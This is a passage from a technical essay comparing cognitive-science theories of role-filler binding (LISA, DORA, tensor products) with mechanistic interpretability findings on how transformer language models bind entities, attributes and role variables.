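The theory could apply to transformers even though they have no firing cycle. Hummel and Holyoak acknowledge that the evidence for synchrony in the brain is controversial, and they do not commit to synchrony. They require only a temporary tag that is independent of a unit's activity, and they mention a network that uses imaginary numbers as the tag. The binding identifiers that researchers have proposed for language models could also serve as tags.

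### How many bindings fit

The number of bindings LISA can hold is the length of the cycle divided by the length of a burst of firing. Hummel and Holyoak estimate from recordings in the visual systems of cats and monkeys that four to six groups of units can be active while out of step with one another. Each group is a role with its filler, so the nurse and the judge take up two.

Embedded sentences cause a further problem. In "The clerk knows that the nurse thanked the judge", the whole event of thanking fills the role of what is known. The parts of that event would have to fire together to act as one filler, but they have to fire at different times to preserve who thanked whom. LISA deals with this by switching between "the clerk knows X" and the contents of X.

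An entity in two roles causes a similar conflict. If the nurse thanked the judge and the plumber fears the judge, activating both of the judge's roles in one slot would blend the features of "thanked" and "feared". Shastri and Ajjanagadde's network can activate both roles in one slot because its role nodes have no features to blend, but LISA has to process the two facts one at a time. This limitation comes from letting similar roles share units, and it would affect any system that adds role features to a single copy of an entity.

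### Learning a role by comparison

LISA's roles are hand-coded. *A Theory of the Discovery and Predication of Relational Concepts* (Doumas, Hummel and Sandhofer, 2008) develops LISA into DORA (Discovery Of Relations by Analogy), a model of how people might learn such roles. DORA starts with objects represented only as bundles of features. When it compares an elephant with a bear, the features they share receive input from both and become about twice as active as the rest. DORA then recruits a new unit and connects it to each feature in proportion to that feature's activity, so the unit responds mainly to the shared features. It binds this unit to the bear as a predicate that means roughly "big".

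The new predicate is impure because it also includes "animal", which the elephant and the bear share. Comparing a house with a truck produces another version of "big" that also includes "rectangular". When DORA compares the two versions, it forms a unit that connects to "big" with a strength of 1 and to "animal" and "rectangular" with a strength of about 0.5. Further comparisons refine the predicate.

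A relation needs at least two roles. If DORA has learned "high" and "low" and maps a high bird and a low cat onto a high clock and a low ball, it links the two predicates into "higher than". It can also form more abstract relations, for instance by comparing "bigger" with "higher" to get "more than". In *Comparison and Mapping Facilitate Relation Discovery and Predication*, Doumas and Hummel examine the model's prediction that comparison helps people discover relations.

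Because DORA builds roles from the features of objects, it has to use the same feature units for both. If the features of "thanker" and "nurse" fired together, it would be impossible to tell which belonged to the role. DORA therefore binds a role to its filler by firing their features in close succession. For "the nurse thanked the judge", the order is thanker, nurse, thanked, judge.

On this account, a learner may or may not acquire a general agent role. Comparing several people who thank someone would produce the role "thanker", and comparing thankers with helpers might produce something closer to "agent". If nearly all the examples were human, "human" would remain part of the role. Doumas and colleagues cite evidence that children's early relational concepts include properties of the related objects.

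By the same reasoning, a role might span thematic and conversational cases if those cases have enough in common. A character who speaks in a story and a user who writes a message both produce words, so comparing them could yield a common "speaker" role. Being thanked and holding judicial office have much less in common, so DORA would have little from which to build a shared role.

DORA starts with features such as "more" and "less", and Doumas and colleagues concede that where these come from is largely unsolved. *A theory of relation learning and cross-domain generalization* (Doumas, Puebla and colleagues, 2022) describes a later extension of the model that learns the content of relations as well as their structure. Unlike DORA, language models do not learn by comparing two examples and recruiting a unit for what they share. Their training may also strengthen features that many examples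 have in common, but DORA's success in simulations does not establish that this training produces separate roles.

### Does the nurse stay the same?

The main dispute between the two traditions is over role-filler independence, the requirement that binding should leave the codes for the role and the filler unchanged. Holyoak and Hummel argue that tensor products violate it. Since the similarities of fillers and roles multiply, the overlap between nurse-as-agent and nurse-as-patient, for vectors of length one, is

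$(r_{\text{agent}} \cdot r_{\text{patient}})(f_{\text{nurse}} \cdot f_{\text{nurse}}) = r_{\text{agent}} \cdot r_{\text{patient}}$

which is zero if the roles are orthogonal. By this measure, the nurse who thanks has nothing in common with the nurse who receives thanks. Under synchrony the similarities add. If roles and fillers use separate units, the cosine is

$\dfrac{r_{\text{agent}} \cdot r_{\text{patient}} + f_{\text{nurse}} \cdot f_{\text{nurse}}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = \dfrac{r_{\text{agent}} \cdot r_{\text{patient}} + 1}{2}$

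which is one half for orthogonal roles, all of it due to the nurse.

Holyoak and Hummel think people can apply a rule to something new because they represent roles independently of their fillers. They gave LISA examples in which the output repeats the input, such as 1 for 1 and 2 for 2. After a single comparison, it also answered "flower" with "flower", although flowers shared no features with the numbers. It could do this because the role "input" activated the same units whatever filled it. With a tensor product, the code for "flower as input" need not overlap with the code for "number as input". However, LISA was given the predicates "input" and "output" and did not have to learn them, which Holyoak and Hummel acknowledge as a more important criticism.

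The standard reply is that unbinding recovers the same filler vector from nurse-as-agent as from nurse-as-patient. Exact unbinding requires linear independence, but McCoy and colleagues note that recovery can be highly accurate even without it.

One can strengthen this reply, because a network does not even need to know which role the nurse is in. If the role vectors are linearly independent, there is a vector $u$ whose dot product with each of them is 1, and then

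$(f_{\text{nurse}}\, r_{\text{agent}}^\top)\,u = f_{\text{nurse}} = (f_{\text{nurse}}\, r_{\text{patient}}^\top)\,u$

With the agent vector (1, 0) and the patient vector (0.8, 0.6) used earlier, $u = (1, \tfrac{1}{3})$ works, so a single fixed linear step identifies the nurse in either role. Applied to a whole sentence, the same step returns nurse plus judge, which shows who was involved but not who thanked whom.

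Holyoak and Hummel anticipate a related reply, that the filler vectors can represent similarity while the tensor represents only the binding. They answer that tensors inevitably have similarities to one another, and sometimes the wrong ones. For example, negating both the role vector and the filler vector leaves their tensor product unchanged, because the minus signs cancel. However, a role vector and its negative are not linearly independent, so a system designed for exact unbinding would not use both.

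They also answer that the filler vectors themselves change. In their example, a three-way tensor combines a predicate with its agent and patient, and John occupies one set of units as agent and another as patient. This objection does not apply to the sums of role-filler pairs that McCoy and colleagues fit to language models, where the nurse has the same filler vector in every role.

The tensor product preserves the nurse's identity, but a network has to learn to extract it. If a role is new, its dot product with $u$ may be close to zero, and the network will recover the nurse's identity weakly or not at all. In LISA, a new role does not change the nurse's units, so recognition is guaranteed. Holyoak and Hummel are right that this is an advantage, but it holds only for active bindings. In long-term memory, LISA also uses a separate unit for each role-filler pair, and Doumas and colleagues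 say that such units violate role-filler independence.

To test this in a language model, researchers could train a probe to detect "nurse" in sentences where she is the agent, then test it on sentences where she is the patient. If the model used orthogonal roles, a probe that had learned only the nurse-as-agent pattern would fail. Success would be consistent with LISA, but also with a tensor product with overlapping roles, so it would not be enough by itself to distinguish between the traditions.

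### Holographic reduced representations

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representation, from 1991, keeps the code for a pair as small as the vectors that went into it. It uses circular convolution, which sums the entries of the tensor product table along its diagonals, wrapping round at the edges. The tables for the two sentences become

$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix} \rightarrow (1.6,\ 0.8) \qquad \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 0.6\\1 & 0\end{pmatrix} \rightarrow (0.8,\ 1.6)$

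The compressed codes still differ, but some information is lost. The code (1.6, 0.8) could also come from a sentence whose only role is agent, filled by a blend of 1.6 parts nurse and 0.8 parts judge. Holyoak and Hummel object that many tables produce the same compressed vector, so the binding can't be uniquely recovered. The loss matters less if the network only has to choose among known nouns, because an approximate answer may still be closer to the right noun than to any other. As with the tensor product, the filler's code still depends on its role.

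### What the theories predict for different kinds of role

Both traditions treat binding as an operation that works on any content. To represent who wrote a message or who holds an office, LISA would need new role units and a tensor product would need new role vectors, but each would still attach fillers to roles in the same way. If a transformer bound speakers and agents by different operations, that would count against extending either theory to that transformer.

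Both theories allow different roles to have different units. Shastri and Ajjanagadde give every predicate its own role nodes. LISA also has separate role units for each predicate, although similar roles share features. In a tensor product, different kinds of role can occupy separate blocks of the table. Finding thematic and conversational bindings in different parts of a transformer would therefore be compatible with both theories.

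LISA and tensor products differ more clearly on when bindings should interfere. In LISA, every active role-filler pair takes up a time slot, so keeping track of who is a judge leaves less room for who thanked whom, however different the roles are. In a tensor product, interference depends on how much the role vectors overlap, and pairs with orthogonal roles can be added without disturbing each other. One could test this in a language model by increasing the number of facts about people's occupations, keeping the text length constant, and checking whether the model makes more mistakes about who thanked whom. If mistakes increased, and depended more on the number of occupations than on their similarity to the thematic roles, that would suggest that both kinds of role share a limited supply of tags. LISA's estimate of four to six pairs would not carry over to transformers, since it comes from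 the firing of neurons.

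## How transformers link an entity to its attributes

To understand "Ana is a nurse and Ruth is a judge", a reader has to connect each occupation with the right name, although nothing in the word "judge" refers to Ruth. Language models have to do the same, and since 2023 researchers have worked out in some detail how they do it. Linking entities to attributes is the best-understood kind of binding in transformers, so it is a standard of comparison for thematic, conversational and social roles.

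### Tags at separate positions

Suppose a model adds one tag, $s$, to its vectors for "Ana" and "nurse", and another, $t$, to those for "Ruth" and "judge". The four token positions then hold

$v_{\text{Ana}} + s, \quad v_{\text{nurse}} + s, \quad v_{\text{Ruth}} + t, \quad v_{\text{judge}} + t$

If the four vectors were added into one, the tags would not show who has which occupation, because the sum stays the same when the two occupations exchange tags and Ana becomes the judge. A transformer keeps the vectors apart, much as LISA keeps its bindings in separate time slots, and an attention head compares its query with each position before it combines anything. If the tags have length one and are at right angles to each other and to the word vectors, the query $t$ scores 1 against the vector at "judge" and 0 against the vector at "nurse". After the exchange, the two scores are swapped.

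The query $t$ would also score 1 against the vector at "Ruth", so the head might return the name instead of the occupation. A model can avoid this by using two versions of each tag, one for names and one for occupations.

Tagging is closer to the tensor product than it looks. In linear attention, the keys at the two occupations could contain only the tags, and the values only the words. The head would then apply its query to

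$v_{\text{nurse}}\, s^\top + v_{\text{judge}}\, t^\top$

which is a tensor product representation with tags in place of roles. The model never has to store this table in one vector, because attention does the multiplication when the question arrives.

### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that language models use tags of this kind, which they called binding identifiers. Most of their experiments use short texts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about which city one of them lives in. The names are the entities and the countries are the attributes.

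The hypothesis involves two binding functions. $\Gamma_E(e, k)$ is the pattern of activation for entity $e$ with identifier $k$, and $\Gamma_A(a, k)$ is the pattern for attribute $a$ with identifier $k$. For the text about Alice and Bob, the model would compute

$\Gamma_E(\text{Alice}, 0), \quad \Gamma_A(\text{France}, 0), \quad \Gamma_E(\text{Bob}, 1), \quad \Gamma_A(\text{Thailand}, 1)$

When a question names Bob, the model looks for the attribute with Bob's identifier. Nothing else in these activations should affect the answer.

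One prediction is factorizability, meaning that researchers can replace an entity or an attribute without disturbing the rest. Feng and Steinhardt ran LLaMA-30B on a second text with different names and countries. In every layer, they replaced the activations at "France" with those at the second text's first country, and held the activations at the later names and countries fixed. If the new country is Peru, the model should place Alice in Lima and leave Bob in Bangkok. The results fit this prediction. When they also replaced Alice, the model answered correctly for the new name, and when asked about Alice, it gave roughly equal probabilities to all the candidate cities.

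The hypothesis also predicts position independence. If the identifier is part of the activation, it should stay with "Alice" wherever "Alice" appears to be. LLaMA models apply position information inside the attention step, so researchers can make the heads treat the vector at "Alice" as if it were at the position of "Bob". Swapping the apparent positions of the two names barely changed the answers. Swapping those of the countries had a small effect, because countries in later positions became more likely whoever they belonged to. Feng and Steinhardt regard this as a separate bias towards later text and correct for it when computing accuracy.

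These tests show where the binding information is, but not what form it takes. Feng and Steinhardt's further hypothesis is that the binding functions simply add the identifier:

$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$

No one can observe $b_A(0)$ or $b_A(1)$ directly, but their difference is easy to estimate. Subtract the activation at the first country from the activation at the second, average over 500 samples, and the countries themselves cancel out. Adding the difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should then exchange the two identifiers and send Alice to Bangkok. The same procedure works for names. Accuracy here means agreement with the original text, so a score near zero means that the model exchanged the two cities:

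| Identifiers exchanged | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97 percent or higher. Swapping the country identifiers also shows why separate positions matter. The swap adds to one country's vector exactly what it subtracts from the other's. The answers reverse even though the sum of the two vectors stays the same.

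The altered bindings also affect later reasoning. In a harder version of the task, LLaMA-65B was also given facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asked for Alice's favourite colour. Exchanging one set of identifiers reduced accuracy from 73–79 percent to 24–28 percent, and exchanging both sets brought it back to 71–77 percent.

### How general are the identifiers?

Feng and Steinhardt found that weighted sums of identifiers often work as identifiers too, so identifiers do not behave like a list of discrete symbols. When two identifiers are close together, however, the model confuses the pairs they mark, and its accuracy falls to about the level of guessing. A model that has to keep many pairs separate might therefore run out of identifiers that are far enough apart.

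The identifiers also transfer between tasks on different subjects. With three people and three countries, the researchers replaced the identifiers in the text with ones estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 80 percent with identifiers from texts about people's favourite foods and 71 percent with identifiers from texts about coloured shapes, compared with 88 percent for identifiers from the same task and 33 percent for guessing. Identifiers from a text that listed all the people before all the countries did as well as the original ones, at 87 percent. This is evidence for shared activation directions, the strictest kind of sharing, though all these tasks attach an attribute to an entity.

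Some bindings don't rely on identifiers. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13B, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, lettered options such as "A: Negative" and "C: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They then swapped the letters in a second prompt and copied its activations into the first, but only at the last few characters of each option's line. The text at those positions was the same in both prompts. If the model had linked letters to options through identifiers, those would also have been the same, and the copying would have had no effect. Instead, it almost completely swapped which letter went with which option. The model had apparently stored each letter together with its option, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

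Researchers have since studied how such identifiers emerge in training and used them to read whole propositions out of a model's activations. Other researchers have changed the original account by identifying what the identifiers mostly encode, tracing the attention heads that use them, and finding that the identifiers are not enough once a text contains more than a few pairs.

### Tracking objects in boxes

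Bindings in ordinary text change as people move and objects change owners. Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster designed the best-known test of whether models can follow such changes, called entity tracking. According to *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), the model reads a description of what seven boxes contain, followed by 1 to 12 operations, such as moving an object from one box to another, and then has to state what each box contains. The researchers separately score the boxes that no operation affects, because copying from the initial description gives the right answer for them.

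Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, adapted this task to find the attention heads responsible. They left out the operations, so despite its name their "entity tracking circuit" deals only with fixed pairs. Llama-7B read texts of the form "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", with seven boxes in all, and had to complete "Box F contains the". The circuit has 72 heads in four groups:

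1. At the first mention of the box letter, heads attend to the words in the same clause.
2. At the letter in the question, heads attend to that first mention and pick up the position of its clause.
3. At the final token, heads copy this position from the letter in the question.
4. In later layers, other heads at the final token use the position to attend to the object and copy it into the answer.

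To check that the middle groups carry position, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on a text with a question about the third box. They copied the heads' outputs into a run that had different objects and letters and a question about the first box. The model then named the third object in the new text. The original object and letter did not appear in that text, so the heads could not have carried either. The first group's job is less certain, because the tests for object, letter and position all had little effect on it.

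The 72 heads alone matched the full model's accuracy of 66 percent, while random sets of the same size scored close to zero. In Vicuna-7B, a version of the model fine-tuned on user conversations, the same heads alone reached 97 percent of the full model's accuracy. In two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, they reached 88 to 89 percent. A model can apparently be trained for conversation without replacing the heads that link objects to boxes, but these results do not show that those heads also track who is speaking.

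In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found no sign that CodeLlama-13B keeps a record of every box and updates it as the contents change. At the last token before the answer, linear probes predicted whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent by guessing. Probes for the locations of objects across all the boxes stayed below 30 percent. The layers also did not process the operations in order, since earlier contents of the box were no easier to decode in earlier layers. The model seems to collect everything relevant at once when it reaches the question. A record could still exist in a form that linear probes can't detect, but the errors described below are also evidence against step-by-step updating.

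Tang and colleagues compared the circuits for the initial statement "the peach is in Box 1" and the later instruction "Put the watch into Box 1". Both circuits have the same four groups of heads and pass position along the same directions in the residual stream, but they use mostly different heads at the two earlier stages. When the researchers transferred activations from one circuit to the other, the first group was the most interchangeable, despite having little overlap in heads. Two sentences about the contents of a box can therefore share a procedure while using different heads to carry it out.

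Removing an object works differently. The models bind a location such as "in Box 3" to an object, but they mark an object as removed without binding the removal to a particular box. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model becomes less likely to name the jar for any box. The original benchmark could not reveal this because each kind of object appeared in only one box, so Tang and colleagues wrote texts in which the shortcut would fail. In one, the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0, which should change nothing. CodeLlama-13B wrongly omitted the hat from Box 3 in 84 percent of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 49 percent. When a peach was removed from one box and then put in another, the smaller model omitted the peach 62 percent of the time and the larger one only 1 percent of the time.

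The box task may also understate how well models track entities. Earlier results suggested that entity tracking required at least 7 billion parameters and heavy training on code. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models do far better on naturalistic stories, where readers have to infer changes instead of following explicit instructions about numbered boxes. People were far from perfect on these stories too.

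### Identifiers that encode order

The heads in the box circuits pass on a position. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, concluded that this position is the order of mention. They gave Llama-2-7B texts with seven boxes, took the activation at the box letter in the question, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In layer 8, the activations line up along one direction in the order the text mentions the boxes. Dai and colleagues call this information an ordering identifier.

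Moving an activation along this direction changes the answer. One text put the coffee in Box Z, followed by the stone, the map, the coat, the string, the watch and the meat in six other boxes. Asked what was in Box Z, the model would normally answer "coffee". One step along the direction changed the answer to "stone", two and three steps both gave "map", and four, five and six steps gave "string", "watch" and "meat". The model never answered "coat" because each place in the order occupies a range of values, and steps of a fixed size can land twice in the same range or skip one. The results were similar for texts about who sold, moved or brought an object.

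This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding of position independence, because it concerns an item's order in a list rather than its token's location in the text. Feng and Steinhardt changed the apparent location of a token after the model had computed its identifier. The second item in a list is still second wherever its token is. Dai and colleagues confirmed the difference by putting filler such as "I will find out that" at the beginning of the text. This moved every box without changing the order, and values along the direction had almost no correlation with the length of the filler.

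More surprisingly, the match between an object's place in the order and a box's place was only slightly weaker in texts that don't relate the objects to the boxes, such as "the coffee and Box Z are scattered around". The direction seems to encode the order in which the text mentions things, whether or not they belong together. If each box contains one object and the text lists them in turn, the model can answer the question from this order alone. This may be why Feng and Steinhardt's identifiers transferred so easily from foods to capitals, since being mentioned first, second or third means the same in both.

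Still, order of mention can be useful in texts that do not pair things one to one. Dai and colleagues also tried texts with several objects in the same box, and distance along this direction distinguished related pairs from unrelated ones better than distance along the other directions did. But they examined only activations in the question, so they could not say how the model assigns the order when it first reads the text.

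### One story, two lookbacks

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the whole process from the first mention of an entity to the model's answer. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other is doing. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

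The explanation relies on an operation they call a lookback. The model copies one piece of reference information to two places. The copy at an earlier token is the address, and beside it is the payload, which is whatever the model may need later. The copy at a later token is the pointer. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key, and because they match, the head fetches the payload. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the story about Bob and Carla unfolds as follows:

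1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at "Carla" and "cup" contain their ordering identifiers, second character and second object.
2. Attention copies these identifiers to "coffee", where they form an address in layers 33 to 38. The payload beside them is the ordering identifier of the coffee itself, second drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies "second character" and "second object" to the final token by layer 34. Together they make up the pointer.
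4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the final token receives the payload "second drink", which it holds in layers 34 to 52.
5. "Second drink" now acts as the pointer for another lookback. It matches the same identifier at "coffee", and between layers 52 and 56 the model fetches the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call step 4 the binding lookback and step 5 the answer lookback. The detour through "second drink" is surprising, since the model could have fetched "coffee" directly, but it leads to a specific prediction. If Carla goes first in another story and fills the cup with tea, the final token should hold "first drink". Copying that token's vector into the original run should make the model answer "beer", the first drink in the original story, although the right answer is "coffee" in that story and "tea" in the other. Across 80 pairs of stories, the model consistently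 gave the predicted answer when the researchers copied the vector at any layer from 34 to 52. When they copied it after layer 56, the model gave the other story's answer, here "tea", in all 80 pairs, because by then the vector contained the word.

The researchers tested the earlier steps in the same way. Changing the identifiers at both "beer" and "coffee" in layers 33 to 38 redirected the model to the wrong drink. Changing the identifiers at the characters and objects in layers 20 to 34 had this effect only if they held the vectors at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the address and the pointer changed together and still matched. A model that merely associated "Carla" with "coffee" would not behave like this.

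All 80 cases were ones the model had answered correctly, and each story had two characters. With only two drinks, "second" could equally mean "last" or "most recent". The stories in which nobody sees anything are also weak evidence about belief as such, because "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?" The researchers found similar mechanisms in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

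If the story states that Carla can observe Bob's actions, the correct answer to what she believes is in the bottle changes from "unknown" to "beer". Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback to explain how the model makes this change, in which the sentence about who can see whom produces a visibility identifier. This identifier stays in that sentence as an address and is also copied to later tokens as a pointer. Changing the model's representation of the visibility sentence alone altered the answer in layers 10 to 23, and changing its representation of the later tokens alone altered it after layer 31. Between these ranges the researchers had to change both, as expected if the model was matching the pointer with the address. They could not determine exactly what this lookback fetches, though the results are consistent with it fetching the ordering identifier of the character being watched.

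### Position, word or direct pointer

Ordering identifiers work well for two or three pairs, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues doubted that they were enough for long lists. They call the three retrieval methods described earlier positional, lexical and reflexive. Positional retrieval uses a group's place in the list, lexical retrieval uses the word in the question, and reflexive retrieval follows a direct pointer. In ordinary text, all three give the same answer, such as "tea" when the question is what Tim loves.

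To separate them, the researchers designed pairs of texts:

- Original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Other text: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They copied the vector at the final token from the other text into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer depends on what this vector contains:

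| Information in the copied vector | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| Positional: the second group | jam |
| Lexical: the word "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive: a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because the copied vector might already have contained the answer to the other question. So the researchers replaced "pie" in the other text with "cod", a word that did not occur in the original. When they copied the vector at the same layer as before, the model did not answer "cod", so the vector must have held a pointer that had no target in the original text. When they copied it one layer later, after retrieval, the model did answer "cod".

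The mixture appeared in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the nine models did all ten tasks, which ranged from music festivals to laboratory experiments, and the others did one or both of two tasks. In the middle of long lists, where the positional signal is weak, many answers came from groups near the position it indicated, so the signal was still present but blurred. A probe for a group's position also did worse in the middle of longer lists. One would expect this if the model had to fit many identifiers into the limited space that Feng and Steinhardt described.

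Lexical and reflexive retrieval make up for this in different circumstances. When the answer is the last item in its group, the model relies mainly on the word in the question. When the answer comes first, as in "Who loves tea?", the model relies more on the reflexive pointer. In gemma-2-2b-it, this pointer requires an extra step, in which the word in the question attends back to the same word in the text. Blocking this step reduced accuracy to 6 percent. When the model could use lexical retrieval, accuracy was still 90 percent after blocking attention from the word in the question to all the listed entities.

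Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three signals in a formula for the score of each group $i$:

$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups indicated by position, word and direct pointer. The first term is a bell curve around $i_P$ whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list, so it can be wider in the middle. The other two terms each raise the score of a single group. The researchers fitted the weights to the answers of gemma-2-2b-it after interventions on lists of twenty groups. On data not used in the fitting, the formula's probabilities had a similarity of about 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical. The "95% agreement" in the paper's abstract is this similarity between probabilities averaged over many trials, not the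 share of individual answers predicted correctly.

A formula that put all the probability on the group indicated by position scored only 0.44, which is worse than treating all groups as equally likely. Much of the three-signal formula's improvement over this comes from allowing position to be imprecise, since the bell curve alone, without the lexical and reflexive terms, scored between 0.69 and 0.84. Those two terms are still necessary, and which one matters more depends on where the answer comes in its group. When the answer came first, leaving out the reflexive term lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.69, while leaving out the lexical term hardly changed it. When the answer came last, the lexical term mattered more.

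The balance also changes with text length. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, lexical retrieval became weaker, and the positional signal almost disappeared from the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest that this may help explain why models often fail to use information in the middle of long texts.

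### One procedure, several kinds of pointer

Transformers bind entities through a mixture of methods. In all three methods of retrieval, the final token holds a pointer, and attention matches it with something at an earlier token. The methods differ in what the pointer specifies, which can be "the second group", "Ann" or "pie". Most of the evidence on retrieval supports a single procedure if every such lookback counts as the same one. There are at least three procedures if the same kind of information must also be matched by the same route, and the direct binding of letters to options in Tulu-13B may be a fourth. Removal does not fit the pattern well, since the mark that affects the answer is attached to an object rather than a pair.

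The mixture also complicates comparisons with other kinds of role. A sentence about thanking has two participants, whereas a long chat may contain twenty messages. A model could use the same machinery for both and still rely on position in the sentence and on other signals in the middle of the chat. To test whether two kinds of role share a mechanism, researchers would have to match the number of items, the position of the relevant item, and whether the answer comes before or after the word given in the question.

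## Identifiers, role variables and word associations

Binding identifiers keep groups of items apart. The experiments on them provide much less evidence about how a model represents each item's role within its group, because the word itself usually indicates the role. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, for example, drew the words for each role from separate sets. In sentences like "Ann loves ale", a person always loved a drink, so the model never had to work out which item had which role.

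An *identifier* marks which group an item belongs to, such as the first event in a text. A *role variable* marks the part the item plays in its group, such as agent, and has the same form whatever the group or filler. An *association* is a fact about a word that the model learned in training, for instance that "judge" is usually the subject of "sentenced". A model has to assign identifiers and role variables afresh for each text, whereas its associations are already in its weights.

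### Two thanking events

Take the text "The nurse thanked the judge. The plumber thanked the clerk."

| Person | Identifier | Role variable |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Event 1 | Agent |
| Judge | Event 1 | Patient |
| Plumber | Event 2 | Agent |
| Clerk | Event 2 | Patient |

Identifiers alone would pair the nurse with the judge and the plumber with the clerk, but they wouldn't show who thanked whom in each pair, which leaves four possible readings. Role variables alone would show that the nurse and the plumber gave thanks, but not whom each of them thanked, which leaves two. Only the combination gives the right reading. Word associations don't help, since any of these people might thank any other.

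If a text describes $n$ events of this kind, a model with only identifiers is left with $2^n$ possible readings, while a model with only role variables is left with $n!$. For ten events, that is 1,024 readings compared with 3,628,800, so a model needs identifiers more as the text gets longer.

Both kinds of mark are still not enough if one mention of a person belongs to two events. In "The nurse thanked the judge, who thanked the clerk", the judge is the patient of one event and the agent of the other. Adding all four marks to the vector at "judge" would bring back the binding problem, because the sum would not show which role goes with which event. A transformer could avoid this by storing the second role at "who". *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work on identifiers leaves open how models maintain several relations for one entity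 across sentences.

Role variables and associations can both affect the same answer. Dawlah and colleagues report results for four sentences about a doctor and a lawyer, in which the doctor is either agent or patient and comes either earlier or later. They measured the log ratio of the model's probabilities for "doctor" and "lawyer", which is positive when the model names the doctor as the agent. In both positions, it was positive when the doctor was the agent (8.75 and 8.37) and negative when the doctor was the patient (−1.00 and −2.38).

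The figures are lopsided, however. If $a$ is a constant lean towards "doctor" and $r$ is the effect of the role, then averaging over position gives

$a + r = 8.56, \qquad a - r = -1.69$

and so $a \approx 3.4$ and $r \approx 5.1$. The lean might be an association between doctors and acting, or "doctor" might just be a likelier word than "lawyer". Either way, if the effect of the role had been less than two thirds as large, the model would have named the doctor every time while still representing the role. A wrong answer about who did what is therefore weak evidence that a model has no role variable.

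### Role variables in pretrained models

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for role variables in a task where associations are useless. The model sees groups of three arbitrary words that follow one of two rules. Under ABA the third word repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. Given

cup road cup, leaf rain leaf, salt door

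the next word should be "salt". Psychologists have used rules like these to study learning in seven-month-old infants. Llama-3.1-70B was right 95 percent of the time after two complete examples, and Yang and colleagues propose that it finds the answer in three stages:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* at the second "cup" attend to the first "cup" because the words match. They copy its place in the group, not the word itself, so the vector at the second "cup" now contains the variable A. In "cup road road" they would attend to the first "road" and copy B.
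2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the end of the text attend to the last word of each complete group and collect its variable. Both groups have A there, so the heads predict A.
3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* use A as a pointer to "salt" and copy that word into the answer.

The last stage needs an identifier as well as a role variable, because "cup", "leaf" and "salt" are each the A of their group and only the third group's A is correct. Yang and colleagues assume that the model attaches variables to words by adding a tag, as in Feng and Steinhardt's account, but they did not test this.

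To tell variables from words, they copied activations between texts like these:

| Text | Answer | Variable | 
|---|---|---|
| Original: cup road cup, leaf rain leaf, salt door | salt | A |
| Other rule: road cup cup, rain leaf leaf, door salt | salt | B |
| Other order: cup road cup, leaf rain leaf, door salt | door | A |

The first two texts have the same answer but different variables. Copying an activation from the second text into the first should change the answer to "door" if the activation contains the variable, but leave it as "salt" if the activation contains the word. Copying an activation from the third text should change the answer only if the activation contains the word. In Llama-3.1-70B, the heads in the first two stages behaved as if they carried variables, and those in the third as if they carried words. Disabling the most important heads of any one type soon reduced the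 probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers disabled the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost every head in the model to get that effect.

Symbolic induction heads differ from ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Across all heads in the model, scores for the two abilities correlated at only 0.11.

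The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads retain some information about the particular words. But a decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of words was over 98 percent accurate on completely different words, so part of the output does not depend on the filler. This partly satisfies Holyoak and Hummel's requirement of role-filler independence.

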